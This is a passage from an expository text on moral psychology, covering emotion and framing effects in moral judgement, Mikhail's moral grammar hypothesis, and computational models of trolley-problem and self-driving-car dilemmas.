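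Closer study has mostly failed to confirm the effect. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies and found that disgust made judgements only slightly harsher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. After correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, they found no clear effect. In 2020 eleven research groups repeated an experiment that Prinz had co-written, in which a bitter drink had made people's judgements harsher. They tested more than 1,100 participants and found no effect.

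Even a reliable effect could be interpreted in different ways. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* treats smells as something that disturbs performance but reveals little about competence. Jones (2006) similarly argues that people who really understood moral concepts would withdraw their judgement if they learned that hypnosis fully explained it. This is a fair use of the distinction between competence and performance, because researchers can name the disturbing factor and remove it.

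Reviews of the wider evidence also count against Prinz's view. Eggers finds no compelling evidence that emotion is necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?* concludes that people reliably feel emotions only when the conduct they are judging affects them or people they value. If so, they often judge strangers' behaviour without feeling much.

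### The force of the agent's muscles

A narrower theory is that people react emotionally to particular ways of causing harm. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, compared four versions of Footbridge. The agent pushed the man by hand, pushed him with a pole, or dropped him through a trapdoor using either a nearby or a distant switch. Participants judged pushing with the pole less acceptable than using the nearby switch. Neither touching the man nor distance from him made a significant difference. The researchers concluded that people object to personal force, meaning force that comes directly from the agent's muscles.

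They also regrouped 19 of the stories from Cushman's 2006 experiment, which had appeared to show that physical contact matters. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

| | With personal force | Without personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Personal force made a significant difference only when the harm was a means. A new experiment had the same result with a man on a narrow footbridge who is in the way of someone running to a switch. People were more willing to accept the runner knocking him off accidentally while rushing than pushing him aside. The experiment also included two loop cases like those of Ned and Oscar, but the man was not called a "heavy object". This time people rated the two cases about equally, which suggests the insulting phrase may have caused some of the earlier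 difference.

These results are another reason to add bodily force to Mikhail's rules, but they don't show that a program needs feelings. A programmer can record in the act tree where a force comes from, because that is a fact about the event. Greene and colleagues themselves suggest that part of the mind monitors plans of action and rejects any meant to cause harm through direct force, which a program could also do.

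### Learned aversion as a calculation

In 2013 Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett each proposed that a branch of computer science called reinforcement learning could explain the emotional response. A reinforcement learner chooses actions by estimating their value in one of two ways. A model-based learner predicts what each action would lead to and compares the outcomes. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and looks it up, without predicting what will happen this time.

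The stored value comes from experience. After each attempt, the learner moves it part of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a child's value for pushing people starts at 0, each push leads to tears and a scolding that together count as −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one push, to −2 + 0.2 × (−10 + 2) = −3.6 after the second, and to −4.88 after the third. Flipping switches rarely has bad results, so its value stays near zero.

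In Footbridge, the model-based calculation favours the push because it saves four more people than it kills, but the stored value of pushing opposes it. In Bystander, nothing opposes the calculation. This account is close to Greene's theory, except that both sides are calculations and the distinction between them is more precise than the one between "reason" and "emotion".

A sign of stored values is that they persist when an action no longer has its usual result. Rats that have often pressed a lever for food may keep pressing it after the food has become unpleasant to them. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues looked for a similar effect in people by asking them to perform pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. Participants knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or made similar movements that didn't look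 harmful.

Few people have learned from experience not to push strangers in front of trolleys, so the value must belong to a broader category, such as pushing or hurting someone. The same movement could be a shove off a bridge or a push on a swing, so the learner has to classify it before looking up its value, and that classification is an appraisal. To explain why harm as a means seems worse, Cushman suggests that people store values for goals as well as movements. Someone who uses a man's body to stop a trolley has to adopt hitting him as a subgoal, which triggers the stored value of harming people. Harm that is a side effect is not a subgoal, so it doesn't trigger that value. This explanation needs the same distinction between means and side effects as Mikhail's act trees.

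Crockett adds a third system, called Pavlovian, which consists of built-in reactions to reward and punishment. It makes people hold back from actions they associate with harm, which may be one reason they judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. It may also stop them from thinking a plan through once they reach a dreadful step. In Footbridge, the man's death comes before the rescue, so people may stop before they consider the five who would be saved.

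These proposals don't yet explain how a person's own learned reluctance to do something leads them to judge somebody else for doing it. Perhaps people imagine performing the act themselves. In 2014 Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Cushman found that people who disliked the thought of harmless imitations of violence, such as stabbing an actor with a stage knife, also tended to condemn harmful sacrifices. Their distress at other people's suffering predicted this condemnation less well. But this was a correlation, and both attitudes could have come from learning that violence is wrong.

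These theories are useful to a programmer because they treat a stored value as a number. A program can learn that number with the equation above, or receive it from the programmer, and add it to the other considerations. It would then treat pushing as something to avoid without feeling any reluctance.

### What a feeling would have to add

Even if emotion caused every moral judgement, a program could still match people's verdicts. Suppose people appraise Footbridge, the appraisal produces horror, and the horror produces the verdict. If the same appraisal always produces the same degree of horror, the programmer can leave out the horror and connect the appraisal directly to the verdict. Prinz might say that such a program makes no moral judgements because it has no emotions, but Mikhail asked only whether its verdicts would agree with people's.

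The connection would have to allow for differences between people. Patients with ventromedial damage and healthy volunteers read the same stories but judged some of them differently, so a program that received only the story could not match both groups. It could match each group if the programmer gave it a setting for how strongly intended harm counts, like the settings for different societies.

Moods are harder to include, since they can change from hour to hour for reasons unrelated to the case. If a program ignored them, its judgement would sometimes differ from a particular person's on a given day. The disgust experiments suggest that this would seldom matter, and where it did, the programmer could reasonably treat the mood as a disturbance of performance.

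To show that a program without feelings could not reproduce human moral judgement, someone would have to find cases that people appraise in exactly the same way but judge differently because of how they feel. The difference in feeling would also have to persist in calm, considered judgements and be impossible to predict from any description of the case or the person. The feeling would then carry information missing from any appraisal, and a programmer could not supply it.

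## Framing effects and the claim that moral judgement runs on rules of thumb

A person's mood can change their verdict on a case even though the case stays the same. Verdicts can also shift with how the case is presented, for example when it is reworded or follows a different story, which psychologists call a framing effect. Framing effects are awkward for the moral grammar hypothesis because a stable set of rules should give the same verdict on the same case. Some researchers think that people instead judge by heuristics, rules of thumb that use little information and can go wrong outside the cases they suit.

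### Do the rules of thumb misfire?

In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied Kahneman and Tversky's work on errors in judging probability to morality. On this account, people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead. Someone deciding how heavily to punish a company may go only by how outraged they feel. In one of Sunstein's experiments, people awarded the same punitive damages whether or not the wrongdoing was easy to detect, although a fine meant to deter has to be larger when most offenders escape.

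In another of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars. Drivers of Car A had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of Car B had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill them. More than two thirds chose Car A, even though its risk was nearly twice as high. Sunstein thinks they were following a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust, which works well for babysitters but badly for air bags. Koehler and Gershoff were less sure the choice was a mistake, because a safety device that kills people may also do harm by destroying trust.

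Calling such a choice an error requires a standard of correctness. Sunstein (2005) argues in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* that we can identify moral errors without adopting any contentious moral view. The psychologist Jonathan Baron would use a utilitarian standard, on which a judgement is mistaken if following it makes the consequences worse overall. In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein considers the similar claim that duty-based moral thinking as a whole is a rule of thumb that generally works but sometimes goes wrong. Mikhail's programmer does not need to settle this dispute to reproduce people's moral judgements.

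The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a higher opinion of heuristics. He thinks a simple rule can do better than an elaborate calculation if it suits its surroundings, and that how well the same rule works depends on where it is used. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that 12% of Germans were potential organ donors, compared with 99.98% of Austrians. Germans had to sign up, while Austrians were donors unless they objected. Gigerenzer attributes the difference to a rule that people in both countries follow, which is to keep the default. Sunstein replied in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2008) that moral heuristics do lead to moral errors. If Gigerenzer is right, a program would need information about a person's surroundings as well as their rules.

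### A heuristic still has to appraise the case

Mikhail's main reply, as with emotion, is that people must appraise a case before a heuristic can operate. A made-up heuristic shows how far this reply goes. Suppose people ask these questions in order and stop as soon as they reach a verdict:

1. Does anyone get hurt? If not, the act is permissible.
2. Does the agent lay hands on the victim? If so, it is forbidden.
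3. Does the act save more people than it hurts? If so, it is permissible, and otherwise it is forbidden.

This heuristic permits Bystander and forbids Footbridge. It is also a program, so if people judge by it, that would support Mikhail's claim that a program can match their judgements. However, it doesn't distinguish means from side effects, so it would not support his act trees.

It is easy to find cases that the heuristic gets wrong. It forbids shoving an inattentive man out of a trolley's path if the shove breaks his arm, and it permits dropping a man through a trapdoor to stop a trolley. Adding a question about consent would correct the first error, and asking whether the harm is a means would correct the second. Each added question makes the heuristic more like Mikhail's rules, so the difference between a heuristic and a grammar is partly one of degree.

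Some of Sunstein's own heuristics need quite a detailed appraisal. Sunstein imagines two companies. Company A knows that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers. Company B knows that its product gives each of its ten million customers a one in a million chance of dying. Each could have removed the danger for $100 million. Sunstein predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish Company A more, because they condemn anyone who knowingly causes a death.

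To apply that rule, people must work out what each company knew. If the customers' risks are independent, the chance that Company B kills nobody is only about 1 in 22,000. Company B is therefore substantially certain to kill someone, which meets the legal test of knowledge that Mikhail borrows, so people applying the rules should judge the companies alike. If they don't, a likely reason is that they never did the multiplication. The wording would then have changed the description people applied the rules to, but not the rules.

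Mark Kelman, a legal scholar at Stanford, compares Sunstein with Kahneman and Tversky, who emphasised people's errors. He compares Mikhail with Gigerenzer because Mikhail thinks people judge well by processing a few critical features of a situation. Kelman argues that Sunstein and Mikhail inherit most of the problems of these two schools. Mikhail welcomed the comparison as unusually thorough but thought Kelman had misinterpreted some of the views.

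### Changing the words or the order

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment, from 1981, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. A 2014 project repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size.

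This is weaker evidence against a moral grammar than it seems. A one in three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average, so the two programmes are equal under any rule that multiplies probability by value. Mikhail's model would presumably permit both. The participants said which programme they preferred, and people can change their preference between two permissible acts while still thinking both are permissible.

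The wordings may also differ in meaning, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't rule out that more will survive. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when the text specified exactly 200, though other researchers have since found that it persists even with that wording.

In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked several hundred students how far they agreed, on a scale from −5 to 5, with statements about what to do in trolley cases. Some read that throwing the switch would result in one person's death, and others that it would result in five people being saved. Across the dilemmas, agreement with acting averaged about 0.7 with the "save" wording and −0.8 with the "kill" wording. On average, wording accounted for almost a tenth of the variation in answers to each question.

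But the students had also rated statements in favour of doing nothing, and agreement with those fell from about 0.1 to −1.4. So they preferred acting to doing nothing by about 0.6 of a point in both wordings. The wording strongly affected how willing people were to endorse a statement, but it had almost no effect on which option they favoured. A researcher who asked only about acting would have concluded that the wording changed people's preference.

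Petrinovich and O'Neill also found that answers depended on the order of the dilemmas. Later studies showed that people who have just judged Footbridge are less willing to pull the lever in Bystander, but judging Bystander first has little effect on answers to Footbridge.

In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The order of the cases also influenced whether philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect. In 2015 they encouraged some philosophers to pause and consider other ways of describing each case, but this reduced neither order effects nor the effect of wording in a disease problem. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or had held a stable opinion beforehand, were just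 as susceptible.

Other features that should be irrelevant also affect moral judgement. The course notes *Framing Effects and Mikhail's Linguistic Analogy* describe a 2020 experiment by Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer in which philosophers, like other people, were more willing to kill one person to save nine when they had five alternatives than when they had six. In later work, Wiegmann and Horvath found signs that philosophers resist some kinds of framing better than other people do, but not the framing in the disease problem.

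### Acting on the threat or on the victim

Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich reported a different kind of effect in 2007. Across several dilemmas, people were more willing to sacrifice someone by redirecting the threat than by moving a potential victim. The article's title illustrates the difference by contrasting throwing a bomb on a person with throwing a person on a bomb. Waldmann and Dieterich suggest that intervening on a victim draws attention to what happens to that victim and away from the people who would be saved.

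Researchers sometimes list this result with framing effects, but the two acts themselves differ. A program can tell them apart by recording what the agent moves, just as it can record whether the agent uses bodily force. The result therefore challenges Mikhail's rules more than the idea that people have stable ones.

Judgements about throwing a person on a bomb may not require a new rule, because the person usually serves as a shield, which makes the harm a means. The explanations predict different judgements in another case. Five people sit in a carriage in the path of a runaway train, and the only way to save them is to shunt the carriage into one bystander. The bystander's death is a side effect, so double effect permits the shunt. If people are reluctant to move potential victims, they should object to shunting the carriage more than to redirecting the train.

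### How often framing changes a verdict

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive descriptions, such as lives saved, with negative ones. When different people read the two descriptions, the average difference in judgement was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect.

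For comparison, the table converts the percentages from Hauser and colleagues' trolley experiment into standard deviations, on the rough assumption that opinions follow a bell curve.

| What differs | Share who approve | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a train or pushing a man | 89% and 11% | 2.45 |
| Harm on the loop as a side effect or as a means | 72% and 56% | 0.43 |
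| Positive or negative wording, average | Varies | 0.50 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | Varies | 0.22 |

A shift of 0.22 would raise approval from 50% to about 59%, but only from 11% to about 16% in a case like Footbridge. Wording alone is therefore very unlikely to explain why people judge Bystander and Footbridge differently. But the difference between the loop cases is only about twice an ordinary framing effect, so a small flaw in the wording could explain much of it.

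These averages don't show how many individuals would change their verdict. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) argues that framing makes intuitions unreliable only if it is likely enough to determine them. She estimates from earlier experiments that roughly 80% of intuitions would stay the same. But people may switch in both directions, so if 60 of 100 people approve under one wording and 50 of another 100 approve under the other, anywhere from 10 to 90 people in each hundred could be ones who would switch.

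Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this objection to experiments that show each person only one version. They gave the same people both versions for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of moral judgements. Experiments that show people both versions have to allow for ordinary inconsistency, because some participants would have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same. *The (Un)reliability of Moral Judgments*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes giving different answers to the same question at different times as the simplest kind of unreliability.

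Judgements about what matters in a case may be less affected by framing than verdicts are. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested this idea and found enough support to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. A programmer could therefore ask people whether it matters that the man is used as a means, as well as whether the act is permissible, though their answers might not reflect the rules they use.

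### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that no benefit could justify destroying a species or selling a child. Baron and Mark Spranca called such commitments protected values in 1997. People who hold one tend to care less about amounts, so that destroying one species seems about as bad as destroying several. They also care more about what they do than about what they allow. In a case Baron and Ilana Ritov used, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out two species downstream. People with protected values were especially reluctant to cause this kind of harm to prevent a greater one.

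A program that gave a species infinite value would forbid building a road that had a one in a billion chance of harming a rare beetle, because any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. It also couldn't choose in the dam case, where both options destroy species. A rule against certain acts works better, and Mikhail's model already contains one, since it forbids pushing the man in Footbridge however many people this would save. But someone who refuses to open the dam is following a stricter rule than double effect, which should permit opening it because the two species die as a side effect and the benefit is ten times the harm.

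How firmly people hold protected values depends on how researchers ask. In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often gave up an absolute refusal after thinking of counterexamples. In 2007 Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin measured willingness to trade in two ways. People with protected values were less sensitive to amounts than other people under one method and more sensitive under the other. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, found that judgements depended on whether a dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to consequences. When people evaluated doing harm and allowing greater harm side by side, the total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing did not.

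### Could the appeal to performance fail?

In a 2005 reply to Sunstein, Mikhail objected that Sunstein had offered a theory of performance errors but no theory of moral competence, whereas scientists normally work out how a system operates before explaining its failures. Mikhail also defended using outlandish cases, which Sunstein distrusts. Linguists learn from nonsense sentences and developmental psychologists from impossible events, so an unrealistic trolley problem may reveal something about the mind even if it is a poor guide to what is right.

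Kahneman doubted that moral judgements always rest on something stable. He wrote of the disease problem and a similar case about tax that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". *Framing Effects and Mikhail’s Linguistic Analogy* says that the existence of framing effects doesn't support so strong a conclusion, but also advises against accepting Mikhail's argument without good reason to think that framing doesn't explain the patterns his argument relies on.

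Linguists are justified in appealing to performance to explain judgements that conflict with their theory when they can identify what interfered and show that removing it moves those judgements towards the theory. Most readers reject "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" for the main verb. Once someone explains that it means the horse that was raced past the barn fell, they accept the sentence, as the grammar predicts.

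A moral equivalent would be to let people read both wordings, confirm that they describe the same events, and take as long as they like. A moral grammar predicts that framing effects will then shrink, while the distinctions its rules draw will remain. The results so far are mixed:

- Pausing and expertise did not make philosophers less susceptible to framing, so haste and ignorance are poor explanations of it.
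- In 1993 the psychologist Deborah Frisch found that many biases persist when people see both versions together.
- The difference between Bystander and Footbridge survives comparison, since hundreds of Hauser's participants judged both in one session and still permitted only the first.
- The difference between the loop cases nearly disappears under comparison.

A defender who blames the loop result on pressure to be consistent, as Hauser and colleagues did, can't also use comparison to remove framing effects and call what remains competence. Anyone who attributes answers to performance rather than competence should decide which conditions are undistorted before seeing the results, and accept the answers people give under those conditions.

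With that settled, if calm people who knew that two wordings described the same case still gave opposite verdicts, even in clear cases like Footbridge, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Mikhail's particular rules would fail if removing disturbances repeatedly moved people away from the verdicts those rules predict. The loop cases may already be an example of this.

A rival theory could also make the grammar unnecessary by predicting both the usual verdicts and the framing effects. Wiegmann and Waldmann offered part of such a theory in 2014. In Bystander, the lever starts one chain of events that saves five people and another that kills one. They proposed that Footbridge draws attention to the link between the act and the death, so people who judge it first notice the same link in Bystander. If this is correct, the order effect depends on the causes in the story, so people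 must have represented those causes. The effect would then count against the idea that each case has a fixed verdict, but not against the idea that people reach their verdicts by unconscious computation.

### Judging with limited time and effort

People may have a richer system of moral rules or aims than they can apply in full. In 2024 Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Cushman proposed that moral judgement approximates the agreement everyone affected would reach if they could bargain. Since nobody can negotiate over every small conflict, people use rules and other shortcuts that usually lead to a similar result.

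Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe the limits mathematically. Breadth (b) is the number of individuals or groups that someone distinguishes, plus the number of connections between them. Depth (H) is how many steps ahead they follow the consequences. The cost of thinking about a case is:

cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here α and β set how much effort it takes to represent the situation and to follow it forward, and p is at least 1. When effort is limited, considering more people means thinking less far ahead. If α, β and p are all 1 and a person has 60 units of effort, a breadth of 5 allows a depth of 11, a breadth of 10 allows a depth of 5, and a breadth of 20 allows a depth of 2.

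Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with a moderator of an online network that contains two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Sanctioning someone reduces polarisation immediately but causes resentment, which spreads. The table gives the value of each policy. Values closer to zero are better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector as well |
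|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three and ends up about 0.32 worse off in the long run. The paper calls this loss moral regret. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. A moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as one group cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead the moderator looks.

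The paper also interprets moral theories as ways to save effort. Duty-based ethics rules out some acts in advance, which leaves fewer to compare, and virtue ethics replaces calculation with trained habits. On this view, a rule of thumb and a full calculation can serve the same aim, and two people who share that aim can disagree because they spend their effort differently.

This is a theory without experiments, and it fits some of the evidence better than the rest. It could explain why people overlook distant effects or lump victims together. It doesn't explain why "200 saved" and "400 die" lead to different choices, since both describe the same people and the same consequences. To explain that, it would need to add that wording determines which parts of a situation people represent first. It also suggests that people should come closer to the full calculation when they have more time, but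 the philosophers who paused were as susceptible to framing as those who did not.

### Copying the errors or the rules

A programmer has to decide whether the program should respond to framing. To reproduce people's errors, the program would need the exact wording, the options on offer and any case the person had just read. If it copied only the rules, it would give the same verdict however the events were described, and would sometimes disagree with most people.

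How much framing matters depends on the case. In Footbridge, where a typical change of wording might raise approval from 11% to 16%, a program that always answered "forbidden" would match at least 84% of people under either wording. In the disease problem, a program that always chose the certain option would match 72% of people under one wording and 22% under the other, an average of 47%. A program that changed its answer with the wording would match 75% on average.

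Mikhail's appeal to considered judgements supports copying the rules, because people who see that two descriptions are equivalent often want to treat them alike. Kanwal and colleagues also advise against imitating human judgements directly, because this would reproduce the limits of human thinking along with its aims. But a programmer who leaves out every inconvenient effect as an error risks reproducing a theory of moral judgement instead of the judgements people make.

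The programmer could separate the rules from the effects of wording, order and limited attention by writing them as two components. With both running, the program should predict people's answers in an ordinary survey. With only the rules running, it should predict their answers after they have compared the versions and taken their time. If it predicted the first set of answers but not the second, the rules would be wrong, and the other component would have been compensating for their errors.

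## Programs written by hand or fitted to human judgements

Since 2007, researchers have built programs that produce moral verdicts using rules a person can read. Programmers wrote every rule in some of these programs. In others, they chose which features of a case to include, and a procedure adjusted each feature's weight until the program's answers matched people's.

### Logic programs for trolley cases

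A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules, and general-purpose software works out what follows from them. The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya began writing logic programs for trolley cases in 2007, and the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists a series of their papers. Their early programs worked out the consequences of each option, rejected options that broke a rule such as double effect, and ranked the rest. In later work, they decided whether a harm was a means by checking whether the good effect would still have happened without the harm.

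According to *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), another framework of this kind covered many ethical theories but could apply only one at a time, so it gave no final answer when the theories conflicted. A program that imitates people has to give one, because most people reach a verdict on Footbridge.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a richer logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes and intends. They thought Mikhail's version of the principle was careful but not formal enough for a computer to run. Their version is similar, but the benefit must exceed the harm by more than a set amount, and the agent must wish that the act were unnecessary. They left this last condition out of the program because it is hard to automate reasoning about what someone would prefer if things were different.

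To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. Deleting the man prevents the rescue in Footbridge but not in Bystander. The two cases differed only on this test, so the program forbade the push on causal grounds, although it could also represent intentions.

The test is unreliable when the same person is both harmed and helped, a weakness that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord partly acknowledge. Suppose a drug makes a patient deaf and later cures the patient's infection. The program would delete every statement about the patient, which would also remove the cure, so it would wrongly classify the deafness as a means to the cure.

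The program needed 39 handwritten statements for the switch case and 38 for the push, covering matters such as how a trolley moves along a track and where everyone was standing. Its authors also set the value of a death at −1 and the margin by which the benefit had to exceed the harm at 0.5. They entered the agent's duty to save the people on the main track, and the program derived the intention to save them from that duty. In Mikhail's model, by contrast, the reader presumes a good intention from the story.

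After all this preparation, the computer took about a second to simulate each act and about another second to check the remaining conditions for both cases. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) argues that, in general, putting a problem into a computer language, with all its morally relevant subtleties, is as hard as formalising the moral rules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program also had no way to represent uncertainty, so it could not have judged Eckert's attempt to rescue the child.

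### Working out the intention

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that infers an agent's intention. Its input is a diagram of what the agent can do, what each choice causes, and how much the agent values each result. The program finds the choice that best serves those values, then removes parts of the diagram and tests whether the agent's choice would change. It treats the smallest set of outcomes whose removal changes the choice as intended, and any other outcome the agent foresees as a side effect.

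In Bystander, removing the five people takes away the reason to pull the lever, but removing the man on the side track leaves that reason in place. In the loop case, the program classifies the collision as intended and the man's death as a side effect, just as Mikhail's tree for Footbridge does.

The program can also consider a plan with several steps. Suppose a trolley is heading towards one person on the main track. One lever diverts it to a side track with five people on it, and a second lever can then send it from the side track onto an empty one. Pulling the first lever looks terrible unless the agent means to pull the second too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to permit the first pull if they thought the agent planned to pull both levers.

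An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values, so the program starts with probabilities. It assigns a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible and, otherwise, a 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. It also assigns a 55% chance that the agent favours loved ones, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. It updates these probabilities when the agent acts. The low probabilities of malice serve the same purpose as Mikhail's presumption of good intentions.

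Finally, the program predicts the proportion of people who will call the act permissible. If h is the probability that the agent intended harm, and d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, the formula is:

permissible = 0.8 × f(7 × (0.3 − h)) + 0.2 × f(0.3 × d), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function f turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Intention gets four times the weight of the lives at stake.

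Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people online about 11 versions of Bystander, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. The program's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers about permissibility, intentions and values, but the researchers chose the program's settings to fit those same answers. All 11 versions also had the same track layout, in which nobody on the side track is a means of stopping the trolley, so the correlation doesn't test how the program separates means from side effects. For that, the researchers relied on Mikhail's earlier finding that people object more to the loop.

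The experiments by Levine, Mikhail and Leslie on the presumption of innocence provide a rough test on new data. In the table, the value used for h in the formula is the share of their participants who thought Hank threw the switch "to kill".

| Hank's act and known motive | "To kill" | Formula's prediction | Actually called it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves five, kills one; motive unknown | 2% | 85% | 72% |
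| Saves five, kills one; wanted to kill | 67% | 21% | 49% |
| Saves one, kills five; motive unknown | 5% | 73% | 30% |
| Saves one, kills five; wanted to kill | 82% | 7% | 18% |

The formula puts the four cases in nearly the right order but gives too much weight to motive and too little to the number of deaths. The comparison is not quite fair, because Levine's participants had to choose between two explanations, while Kleiman-Weiner's answered a separate question about each. But it shows how much a close fit can depend on the cases and questions used.

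### Learning the weights from car dilemmas

The Moral Machine website, which also hosted the 42-country trolley survey, collected tens of millions of answers about a self-driving car that must kill one group or another. Each group can contain any mixture of 20 characters, including a girl, an old man, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. With this much data, researchers could learn weights that earlier programmers had to choose by hand.

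*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives each person a set of weights for features such as being young, old or female. The value of an outcome is the sum of these weights over everyone who survives, and the greater the difference in value between two outcomes, the more likely the person is to choose the one they value more. Suppose someone's weights are 1.0 for young, 0.2 for old and 0.3 for female. Saving a girl is then worth 1.3 and saving an old man 0.2. Under the model, this difference of 1.1 means a 75% chance that the person saves the girl.

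The model also assumes that members of a group, such as a country, have similar weights. A few answers are then enough for a reasonable guess about a newcomer. For example, someone who strongly favours infants probably favours pregnant women too. This is one way to handle moral differences between people and societies without writing a separate program for each.

Kim and colleagues used data from 10,000 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and used it to predict the other five. Predictions improved as the samples grew, and the model did better than versions that ignored either individual differences or the group.

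In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer when the model's estimate of their chance of swerving was close to 50%. This is weak evidence for the particular steps in the model, because almost any process that compares two options will take longer when they are nearly equal.

The model learned the weights, but Kim and colleagues supplied the features. Their table of 18 rows and 24 columns specified which features each character had, for instance that the old man was both old and male. They left it to later research to explain how people acquire such categories.

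### Finding the missing features

Someone who chooses the features by hand may leave out an important one. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used a neural network to find such omissions. They fitted a readable model to 12,478,340 human decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should hit. The model gave each character a value and penalised groups that were crossing illegally or that the car would have to swerve to save. It predicted 76.3% of the decisions held out from fitting. A neural network with the same information predicted 77.4%, so it must have used something that the readable model lacked.

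The researchers then looked for dilemmas on which the two models disagreed most. In one, the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally. The readable model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, because the two penalties outweighed her greater value. The network predicted 80%, and 78% actually did. People seemed to follow a further rule that humans come before animals, whoever broke the law. The researchers found a similar preference for the young over the old. They added these two contrasts and four others to the readable model, and its accuracy rose to 77.1%.

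The longer paper *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) repeats the procedure four times on 15,226,477 decisions. "Regret" here means an error that a better model could have avoided.

| Model | What the researchers added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Values for characters, penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
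| Round 1 | Humans or animals, young or old, more or fewer, fit or fat, female or male, high or low status | 76.0% |
| Round 2 | Further contrasts, such as doctors or pregnant women against other people, and finer age groups | 76.4% |
| Round 3 | Combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Round 4 | Combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | Nothing, because it finds its own features | 76.8% |
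| Most common answer to each dilemma | Not applicable | 80.4% |

When the readable model is compared directly with people's answers, the largest errors are often flukes. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants let the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. A researcher who tried to explain the odd result would have added a rule that people don't follow. The network had been trained on millions of other answers, so the odd result did not distort its prediction.

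The four rounds raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but they corrected some badly wrong predictions about particular kinds of dilemma. There was also little room for improvement, because people disagree about the same dilemma. Even a program that always gave the most common answer would be right only 80.4% of the time, and a program can do better only if it also knows who is answering.

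Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries on new participants. When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants saved the person 11 to 28 percentage points less often if that person was a criminal. They were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally on their own than of children crossing with an adult, although one of the four comparisons testing this did not show it. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated a man or a fat person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally, but were less inclined to treat a woman or an athlete this way.

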